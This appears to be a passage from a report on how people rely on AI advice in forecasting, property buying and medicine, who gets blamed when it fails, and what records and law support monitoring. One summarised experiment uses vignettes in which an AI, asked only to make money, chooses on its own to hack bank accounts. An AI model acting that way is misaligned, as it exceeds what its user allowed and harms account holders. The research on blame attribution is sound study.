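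In an early application of the lens model, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to an inkblot test. Kaufmann and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.47 between the estimates and the patients' measured IQ. We can't tell from this correlation alone whether inkblots are poor evidence of intelligence or the psychologists used them badly.

### Weather forecasts

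For decades, weather services have compared their forecasters' predictions with the computer guidance the forecasters start from. If forecasters improve on the guidance by less than before, they may have got worse, or the guidance may now include a correction they used to make themselves.

Suppose the guidance predicts how far the temperature will be above or below normal, and its predictions vary as much as the real temperatures do. Their correlation with the outcome is 0.6. If the temperatures have a variance of 1, the average squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. A forecaster who knows that the predicted departures tend to be too large multiplies each one by 0.6, which reduces the error to 0.64, so her value added is 0.16.

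The developers then build the same correction into the guidance. Its error falls to 0.64, and the forecaster's value added falls to zero, although she is as skilled as before. The correction removes the guidance's conditional bias but adds no new information about the weather, since the guidance's correlation with the outcome is still 0.6. To avoid blaming the forecaster, the service could also apply the correction to the old guidance and measure her value added against that. It would then be zero in both periods.

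The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts points out in *Separating the signal from the noise* that a forecast can do better on the usual measures without gaining predictive skill, and sometimes while losing some. This matters for AI weather models because developers often train them to minimise squared error, which rewards cautious predictions. *Forecast verification using Information and Noise* warns that common scores mix up bias and uncertainty, which makes it harder to compare machine-learning forecasts with others. When an AI model outperforms human forecasters on such a score, part of its lead may come from information they lacked and part from caution they could easily copy.

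Accuracy is also only part of a forecaster's job. The American Meteorological Society (2021) lists interpreting complex data, building trust with users and communicating the likely effects of the weather among forecasters' contributions. The Society represents the profession, and its statement predates the current AI weather models, so it is weak evidence of how much forecasters still improve accuracy. But if they did improve it less than before, that would not show that their warnings had become less useful.

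### Forecasting with language models

Language models can discuss a question with a forecaster as well as give a numerical forecast. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six future events with the help of a model. One group used an assistant told to follow the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Another group used an assistant told to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The control group used a weaker model that gave no predictions.

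Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. The biased assistant may have helped because people ignored its worst advice, or because its advice was still fairly good. The human results alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The control group also had a model, so its results do not measure unaided performance.

The study used only six questions, which is very few even with many participants. After the researchers removed one question with unusual results, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the biased assistant by 29%. If one question can make that much difference, a forecasting office that compares two years with different questions could easily mistake luck for a decline in performance.

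The study found no consistent evidence that assistance helped weaker forecasters most, or that it made crowds less accurate by making people's forecasts more alike. An office should still check its own data for a loss of crowd accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the group's combined judgement. If an office publishes the average of its staff's forecasts, that average could therefore become less accurate even while every member of staff improves.

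The models are also changing quickly, so the one a forecaster uses may be much better a year later. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) describes mixed evidence up to late 2025. Some studies had found that models performed close to or above human level, but expert forecasters still beat AI systems by a significant margin in a public tournament.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small trial that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, to forecast events on Polymarket, a betting site. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecast. Four language models also answered all 30 questions alone. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 25.

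| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| With AI, "Automators" | 24 | 10.4 |
| With AI, "Validators" | 9 | 31.7 |
| With AI, "Cyborgs" | 9 | 3.8 |
| With AI, everyone | 42 | 13.6 |

The last row is a weighted average of the three groups above it. It is only slightly better than the result for people alone and far worse than the result for the models alone, so most of the potential benefit was lost in use.

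Ming sorted the participants afterwards by how they had worked. Automators adopted the model's answer with little further thought, Validators used it to check a guess they had already made, and Cyborgs reasoned back and forth with the model. If nine Automators had worked and scored like Validators, the average score for all participants with AI would have been 18.1, worse than for people alone. A change in working habits could therefore turn a small benefit into a loss even if the models stayed the same.

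This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody assigned the styles at random and two of the groups had only nine people. The labels are also doubtful. People who copied a model should have scored about as well as it did, but the Automators' 10.4 was worse than even the weakest model's 7.1. Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or beat the market, although their 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5. Teams answered different random sets of ten questions and could forecast at different times relative to the market, so some may have had easier questions or more recent news. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger trial.

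A separate group of 30 people used a model that asked questions but withheld answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the model's answers scored 14.9, about the same as people alone. This fits the idea that most of the Automators' advantage came from the model's answers, but the groups were small and recruited separately.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. It used an algorithm to help set cash offers, then renovated the homes and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing the home-buying business. Chief executive Rich Barton implied that the tool had failed when he said the company's error rate had been "far more volatile than we ever expected possible" (The Real Deal, 2021).

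Zillow's investors give a different account in their lawsuit, the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which relies partly on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021). According to the complaint, the algorithm's offers were too low in early 2021 because it had underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow missed its buying targets. Managers then began "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up with a competitor by paying more than the algorithm and the company's analysts recommended. Automatic add-ons raised offers by as much as 7%. Some employees warned that Zillow was overpaying but could not change the policy.

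Part of this is on record from Zillow. In May 2021, its chief financial officer acknowledged that buying was behind plan and that the company was refining its models to catch up with rising prices. In June, Zillow announced that its model now reacted faster to the market. The company bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. The add-ons, however, are allegations based on the accounts of current and former employees.

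The rise in purchases fits both explanations, because a revised model and an add-on would each have produced higher offers. Both changes came within a few months, so comparing the first quarter with the third cannot separate their effects. Fortune (2022) puts more emphasis on the algorithm, reporting that by the spring of 2021 it was having difficulty predicting prices in an overheated market.

American home prices rose by an average of 17.5% between late 2020 and late 2021, according to the technology site Input, so a general fall in house prices is not the explanation. But growth may have slowed where Zillow was buying, and a model fitted to the earlier rapid growth would then have set prices too high.

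The sellers' choices are another possible cause. Darden's business-school case study *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* points to adverse selection, in which owners who know their home's faults are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose half of a company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If 80% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $12,000 per purchase, even though its offers were right on average. The errors on purchased homes are therefore a poor measure of the model's accuracy on all homes.

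Zillow wrote down its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Lawsuit Accuses Zillow Execs Of Misleading Shareholders*. That is about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, roughly what the maximum add-on of 7% would come to on a $450,000 home. The add-ons could therefore explain most of the loss if nearly every offer included the maximum, but much less if few did. The write-down was also partly a forecast. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but Input reports that it lost $93 million.

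Dividing the loss among the stages would require the price at each stage for every home. Suppose the model values a home at $400,000, an analyst raises this to $405,000, and a 7% add-on brings the offer to $433,350. If the home turns out to be worth $410,000, the model's and analyst's values were both too low, and the add-on caused the whole overpayment. If it is worth $380,000, the company has overpaid by $53,350, with $20,000 coming from the model, $5,000 from the analyst and $28,350 from the add-on.

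Even with those records, treating the add-on as a bad forecast would be misleading. Like the retailer's stock targets, it served another purpose, which was to persuade more owners to sell. It is for the court to decide whether Zillow misled its shareholders about its decision to use the add-on. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing at its last review in November 2024.

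## Whom do incident reports and observers blame?

Zillow's chief executive blamed the company's forecasts for its losses, while its investors blamed managers who had paid more than the forecasts supported. Such disputes are common after a decision made with AI advice goes wrong. Few organisations have experiments to settle them, so people rely on incident reports or their own sense of who was responsible.

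### Reports to the US regulator

The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. Australian researchers analysed 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 about 25 devices that use machine learning. They attributed each problem either to the device or to how someone had used it.

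| | Reports | Reports of harm to a patient | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device problems | 248 (93%) | 33 | 13% |
| Use problems | 18 (7%) | 10 | 56% |

Reports of use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The data are weak evidence that devices fail often or that user errors are dangerous.

One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Up to 22% of the other 82 may have involved use problems. Problems with data input contributed to 218 of all the reports (82%). In 203 of these, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault, so most of the input problems were not drift. The other 15 involved faulty data. Another 25 reports concerned errors by the algorithm itself.

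The ratio of 4.2 depends heavily on which harmless problems people report. Suppose 1,000 device problems and 1,000 use problems occur, 50 of each kind harm a patient, and every harmful one leads to a report. Manufacturers also report 330 harmless device problems, because a malfunction may cause harm next time. They report only 40 harmless use problems, because few users mention a mistake that hurt nobody. Harm then appears in 13% of the device reports and 56% of the use reports, as in the real data, although both kinds of problem are equally likely to harm a patient.

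Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and the researchers had to rely on the reporter's account of what went wrong. In five cases, a consumer heart monitor displayed "normal sinus rhythm" to someone who was having a heart attack. The manufacturer called these use errors because the monitor detects irregular rhythms and is labelled as unable to detect heart attacks. The researchers therefore classed them as use of the device for something it was not made for, which this report calls misuse. One of the five people delayed seeking emergency care because the monitor "said nothing was wrong".

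One could also blame a display that lets a frightened person read "normal" as "healthy". Moving these five cases to the device category would reduce the share of use problems from 7% to 5%. It would also raise the harm ratio from 4.2 to about 5.2, because the researchers counted only one of the five as harm.

### What the categories leave out

Counting the database's own categories without reading the reports gives an even less reliable answer. Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). The person filing a report classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, with no option for user error. Filers classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions.

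One blood glucose meter accounted for 275 of the reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. Many of the written descriptions attributed the problem to the user. One person had used expired test strips, and according to another report, the user had misused the device. Under the extreme assumption that all 231 were user errors, the share of malfunctions in the whole dataset would fall from 91% to 66%.

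The injury and death categories have similar problems. One company filed an injury report after a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, but its investigation blamed a human analyst, not the software. The database also contained two death reports, and neither attributed the death to the device.

The results also depend on what counts as an AI device. The Australian researchers left out blood glucose meters because they found no evidence in the regulatory documents that the meters used machine learning. A mammography machine dominates their data, while a glucose meter and a system for identifying microbes together account for 63% of the reports in Babic and colleagues' data.

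Drift rarely fits any category. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that case alone doesn't show that the tool malfunctioned. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single patient's report would reveal it. Under-reliance is just as hard to see. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it, and they have no reason to tell the regulator.

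Missing details make it harder still to explain a decline. The event date was missing from 32% of the reports, so an investigator could not check whether those problems began after a software update. The location was missing from all of them. The database also does not record how often people used each device, so a rise in reports may only mean a rise in use. Incident reports are good for discovering how a tool can fail, but they cannot show how much of a decline each kind of failure caused.

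### Do use problems lead to recalls?

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The researchers combined MAUDE reports with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries and checked which kinds of problem preceded or accompanied a recall. A device can appear in several rows of this table.

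| Type of problem reported | Devices with the problem | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| All devices in the study | 903 | 43 (5%) |

Devices with usage problems had an estimated 3.3 times the recall rate of those without, after adjustment for other device characteristics. The 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a very large one. Ren and colleagues counted a factor as increasing the risk if there was at least an 80% probability that it did, which is a fairly lenient standard.

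The "insufficient information" category had almost the same estimate, 3.1, so reports that failed to identify a problem were about as closely associated with recalls as reports that blamed usage. Both categories may mainly pick out devices that attract many complaints. The study also seems to have counted problems reported at any time before its end date, so some of the safety notices may have been announcements of the recall itself.

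Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice. The study is therefore weak evidence that poor use leads to recalls, and better evidence that public reports miss many problems serious enough to cause a recall.

### Correcting the wrong part of a decision

The people who write incident reports may also be mistaken about what went wrong, especially if they learn the outcome long after the decision. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval battle game. The 26 players in the analysis each divided five aircraft between defence and attack, making one decision a minute for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Players received a final score after each of six games.

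Scores depended mostly on when players defended. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several immediately. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, and the timing of the attack affected scores much less.

After a bad game, many players delayed their attack but kept the same defensive strategy. They did this much less often after a good game (p = 0.002). In effect, they stopped following the adviser whose advice mattered less and left the more damaging part of their play unchanged.

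Parakh and Feigh used players' moves to infer what the players blamed, but a player who delayed an attack may have wanted to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, without blaming the attack adviser. Some players also changed their defence after a loss. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about users' explanations of a decline. For example, a doctor who uses one tool for diagnosis and another for dosing may start to distrust the wrong one after hearing a month later that a patient got worse.

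### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, responsibility may fall on a person who had only limited control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In EPIC's summary, blaming the person protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish developed the concept of the "moral crumple zone" from well-known accidents and their media coverage. It applies to cases in which a person had little control but got most of the blame. A doctor blamed for carelessly ignoring a good warning would not be an example, because she could have acted differently.

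In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much control the user had. In five online experiments, each with 50 to about 160 British and American participants, people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

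In one version, the user asked the AI only to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants in the first experiment rated the AI's blame at 78 points and the user's at 45. In another version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts, and the ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. People therefore mostly blamed whoever chose the harmful act. This contradicts a simple version of the crumple zone, in which the human takes the blame regardless of control.

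However, participants judged humans more severely than AI systems in the same role. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The ratings below show how much participants thought each one caused the losses.

| Role | When a human had it | When an AI had it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders someone to hack the accounts | 82 | 56 |
| Carries out that order | 84 | 62 |
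| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Decides to hack the accounts and does it | 93 | 80 |

Advice-giving tools are closest to the swapped version, in which the AI proposes and a person acts. In that version, the person got the higher rating even when the AI had ordered the crime. But a person can refuse to rob a bank, so their control was not limited. A nurse who never receives a warning because of a data fault has much less choice, and none of the experiments covered that situation.

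Blame also depended on who or what else the story named. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, ratings of the user who had asked only for money fell, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. When they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the same user's rating for causing the losses fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same. An incident report that lists the data feed, the model and the alert software separately might therefore make a nurse seem less responsible than one that mentions only "the AI".

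These comparisons between experiments are less reliable than comparisons within a single experiment, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups separately and participants in the last three experiments were about eight years older on average than those in the first two.

### Punishment after AI or human advice

Participants lose nothing by giving ratings, so ratings may not show what people would do to someone they blame. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* They asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or another person recommending either the selfish or the generous option.

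A separate group of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each case, they could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point took three from the decision-maker. The table shows the average number of points they spent to punish a selfish choice.

| Advice before the selfish choice | From a human | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |
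| No advice | 5.41 | 5.41 |

Bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and rejecting good advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference.

The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the ratings averaged 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. The evaluators therefore held the decision-maker mostly responsible in both cases, and slightly more so when the adviser was an AI. This fits the crumple zone, but the gap is only two points, and it had no effect on how much people were willing to pay to punish.

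The experiment dealt with selfishness, whereas following faulty medical advice is usually an honest mistake. The evaluators also had no way to punish the adviser, which may have made them pay less attention to who had given the advice.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Courts often have a similarly limited choice. In a study led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a missed brain bleed:

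| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors saw how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Overruling a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist's defence, but it helped little, if at all, that the AI had missed the bleed too. Each of the study's five conditions had at most about 260 people, so the six-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Information about the AI's errors made a larger difference. Without it, Bernstein suggests, people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

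The radiologist in the last row controlled the decision, and the tool worked, so the case doesn't fit Elish's definition. But the set-up shows how a crumple zone could arise without any prejudice among jurors. If the radiologist is the only defendant, a juror who wants to compensate the patient has nobody else to hold liable.

Hindsight also biases the verdicts. A radiologist who dismisses 200 of the tool's warnings and is right about 198 will face a jury only over the other two. If radiologists respond by accepting more warnings, more healthy patients will have unnecessary tests. An analyst would then find that reliance had changed while the tool had not, and might never consider lawsuits as the reason.

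Blame may also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a 2026 follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had judged the scan normal. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Recording the first reading could therefore reduce blame and also help an analyst measure reliance, which requires a judgement made before the AI's advice. AJMC (2026) notes that the study did not test whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

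Following AI advice can protect a doctor even when the treatment is unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. Depending on the version, an AI had recommended a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. The 2,808 participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. In this table, a doctor who gave one dose against the AI's advice had rejected a recommendation for the other.

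| | 1,202 US laypeople | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The treatment and the harm are the same in the last two rows. The AI's support made the non-standard dose seem significantly more reasonable to US laypeople and German doctors, but not to German laypeople. The results in the United States, where juries decide such cases, replicate those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a study of 2,000 adults.

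This is evidence against the crumple zone, since harmful advice gave some protection to the doctor who followed it. The German doctors' views matter most for Germany, where courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint themselves. All the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so most people probably thought the doctor's decision was defensible whatever the AI had said.

### Three questions that blame merges

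Suppose a laboratory changes the units it uses to report a blood test. As a result, a hospital's sepsis score is too low, and in one month it fails to warn about 40 patients with sepsis. Nurses recognise the illness in four of them anyway. Asking who was to blame for missing the other 36 means asking three questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Answer in this example | Evidence needed |
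|---|---|---|
| What caused the decline? | The change of units, which the score could not handle | Test values and scores from before and after the change |
| Who could have prevented it? | The laboratory, the hospital's IT department or the vendor, and nurses in a few cases | What each of them knew and could have done at the time |
| Who should pay? | It depends on the law, contracts and insurance | Legal duties, and a judgement about what is fair |

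Carro and Lagnado asked participants about cause and blame separately, and the answers differed. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, but they blamed the user almost twice as much as the AI. An investigator who used blame to measure cause would underestimate the AI's part in the losses.

Prevention is separate from blame because several people may have been able to stop the same failure. In the version where the developer knew the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, participants blamed the user most but thought the developer had been best able to foresee the harm. In the sepsis example, the IT department might have caught the problem by checking a few scores on the day the units changed. Asking nurses to be more alert would have been much less reliable, since they recognised only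 four cases in 40.

A manufacturer can also accept that it could prevent an error it did not cause. In two of the reports the Australian researchers analysed, the maker of radiotherapy planning software said its product had worked as designed, but that it would consider making the software easier to use. Most other manufacturers that blamed users mentioned no such plans in their reports.

Tacconelli and colleagues separated cause from reasonable care by telling participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm and asking only whether a careful doctor could have made that decision. Malpractice law in both countries generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link to the injury, so a doctor can cause harm without being liable for it. The question of reasonable care can also apply to hospitals and vendors if they have a legal duty to monitor the tool, which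 the next section covers.

Professionals disagree about who should be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Liability may depend on who can afford insurance or who is easiest to sue. If a vendor settles a claim to avoid a trial, the settlement is not evidence that the tool got worse.

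## Who has to find the cause, and who holds the records?

A hospital investigating a decline usually has only some of the records it needs. The company that developed the tool has records of when the model changed and what data it was trained on. The hospital, which regulators call the "deployer", has records of who used the tool, what they decided and often what happened to the patients.

| Record | Usual holder | What it helps to test |
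|---|---|---|
| Model versions and their release dates | Developer | Whether the decline began with an update |
| Training data | Developer | Whether current patients resemble those the model learned from |
| Results at other customers | Developer | Whether the problem is local |
| Alert thresholds and data connections | Hospital | Whether a local setting or data feed changed |
| Use of the tool, staffing and training | Hospital | Whether people use the tool differently |
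| Outcomes | Hospital, or another that later treats the patient | Whether the decisions were right |

The speech program for detecting Alzheimer's, described earlier, shows why an investigator needs both sets of records. The developer knows whose voices it recorded, and the health service knows who its patients are. Rotalinti and colleagues add that some clinicians in this example trusted the program even when standard memory tests contradicted it. The developer would have no record of this, because the test results are in the patients' files.

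The needed record may also belong to a third company. The mammography update that tripled recall rates changed the imaging equipment's software, so the AI developer's version history would not have included it. A company that builds a medical adviser on another firm's language model may not know exactly when that model changed.

Developers can compare customers, which a single hospital cannot do. If 20 hospitals install the same update and accuracy falls at only one, the update alone is unlikely to be the cause. If accuracy falls at four hospitals that share a laboratory system, the data feed is the first thing to check.

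### The minimum record

It is rarely possible to reconstruct these details later, so an organisation has to decide before launch what to save. For each case, a later diagnosis needs at least six items:

| Item | What is hard to determine without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether two cases went through the same tool |
| Inputs as the tool received them | Whether the fault was in the model or the data feed |
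| Advice shown, and whether the user opened it | How many of the tool's errors reached the user |
| The user's judgement before the advice, where feasible | Whether the advice changed the decision |
| Final decision | Joint performance |
| Outcome, or a later expert diagnosis | Whether the advice and the decision were right |

If the tool predicts something that treatment can prevent, the record also needs the treatment.

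*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists missing values and override rates among the things to monitor after launch. A rise in missing values is a useful early sign of a faulty data feed. Override rates are less informative because they can rise for good or bad reasons.

Asking for a first judgement in every case takes time, but a hospital could ask in one case out of ten. Doctors may still resist, because the record would sometimes show that a doctor was right at first and then accepted wrong advice, and a patient's lawyer could use that against the doctor. If doctors respond by entering vague first judgements, the hospital won't be able to use them to measure reliance on the tool.

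The hospital also has to keep the records long enough. If it deletes them after six months and notices a decline after 18 months, it has nothing from the launch to compare with. Keeping everything is expensive and increases the risk to patients' privacy, but a random sample may be enough. A department with 300 cases a week has 3,900 in a quarter. Keeping the complete record for one case in six would provide the 640 or so it needs to detect a five-point fall in joint accuracy.

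### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of June 2024 is in force, according to the EU's official law database, EUR-Lex, but most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and some tools that assist judges, but not ordinary sales forecasting software.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

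| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Must anyone measure use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Developers and deployers | Already applies | No |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Developers | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| Oversee and monitor the system, and keep its logs (Article 26) | Deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the instructions for use require it |
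| Monitor performance after sale (Article 72) | Developers | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | Not explicitly |

The Article 4 duty is the only one of these that already affects hospitals, and the 2026 regulation weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Under Article 14, developers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act recognises over-reliance as a risk but doesn't require anyone to count how often it happens. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that having a human in the loop is not enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors or have no time to look for them. Users could be fully able to override a tool and still miss most of its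 mistakes.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system and to monitor it according to the developer's instructions. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which would be too short for the hospital in the example above. The hospital has to measure how its staff use the system if the instructions call for a quarterly review of accepted and rejected advice, but probably not if they only describe how to report a malfunction. The developer therefore has considerable influence over whether its customers examine their own use of the system.

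Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers where available. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Since human oversight is one of those requirements, a regulator could argue that developers should also examine how users rely on the system. The European Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, which may settle whether they should. The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 72, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start later.

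These duties will not apply to many existing tools, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Drift caused by new patients or new equipment is not a design change, so a private clinic could use an ageing model for years without the duties applying. The exemption may also discourage developers from redesigning models that need it.

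For medical devices, the Commission can also limit requirements that duplicate existing device law, as long as patients keep the same level of protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to remove the hospital's duties.

### What the FDA requires

American device regulation deals mainly with the manufacturer. Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to get planned changes to a device authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make updates within the plan without a new application for each one.

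Rotalinti and colleagues include these plans among the ways to manage drift. The plans should also help with diagnosis, because the manufacturer has to document what it intends to change and how it will test the result. But they are optional, and a test of the model alone can miss a problem with its use. If a plan allows any update that doesn't lower overall accuracy, the manufacturer could release the 98%-accurate version from the earlier example, whose new errors fall on the elderly patients for whom the doctor trusts the tool. The manufacturer would detect this problem only if it also compared where the two versions err or tested the update with experienced users.

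In its 2025 request for comments, the FDA acknowledges that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly with old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions. The FDA asks six groups of questions, including one on which user training and design features keep use safe as systems evolve, and another on what should trigger a closer investigation. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, describes a shift in the agency's thinking from a special approval route for adaptive algorithms to oversight throughout a product's life.

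The request closed on 1 December 2025 and created no new duties. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and nobody had to answer it. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but these reports rarely reveal drift. Bail scores and business forecasts are outside the FDA's authority.

### How often does anyone monitor?

Published evidence suggests that organisations focus much more on launching a tool than on checking it later. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch.

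Yesil concludes that this oversight was "entirely absent", which goes further than the finding. A study written soon after launch may not mention a committee the hospital set up later. Twelve studies is also such a small sample that, even if it were random, the result would be compatible with about a quarter of deployments having formal oversight.

Guidance for developers has a similar gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications on developing and evaluating decision support. Most recommended involving health professionals at various stages, but none suggested involving them in monitoring after the product went on sale.

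Researchers often collect too little data on use to diagnose a decline. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, 32 of which reported only technical performance. Six gave usage rates, from 45% to 89% of eligible cases, and four gave override rates, from 12% to 38%. However, 38 of the 50 used old clinical data, so many had no users to observe. The figures are better evidence that field studies are scarce than that hospitals neglect their logs.

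There may be no public baseline from before the decline. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Manufacturers and hospitals may have unpublished results, but an outside investigator would have to ask for them.

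In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies jointly recommend that departments test a tool on their own patients before adopting it and watch for drifts in accuracy afterwards. They also warn that fatigue and staff shortages may make radiologists more likely to accept wrong advice.

If a fault is equally likely to start at any time, a yearly review will find it six months late on average. In a department with 300 cases a week, a five-percentage-point fall in accuracy would cause about 390 extra wrong decisions in that time. Quarterly reviews would reduce that number to about 100, if each included enough cases to detect the fall.

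Some organisations use clinicians' disagreements with AI tools as a continuous check. In Pulse+IT, an Australian digital health publication, Dr Luckraj describes a feedback loop based on clinicians' overrides at a national virtual care service where she was chief medical officer. She considers it one of the service's most valuable safeguards. But reviewing overrides misses the wrong advice that clinicians accept.

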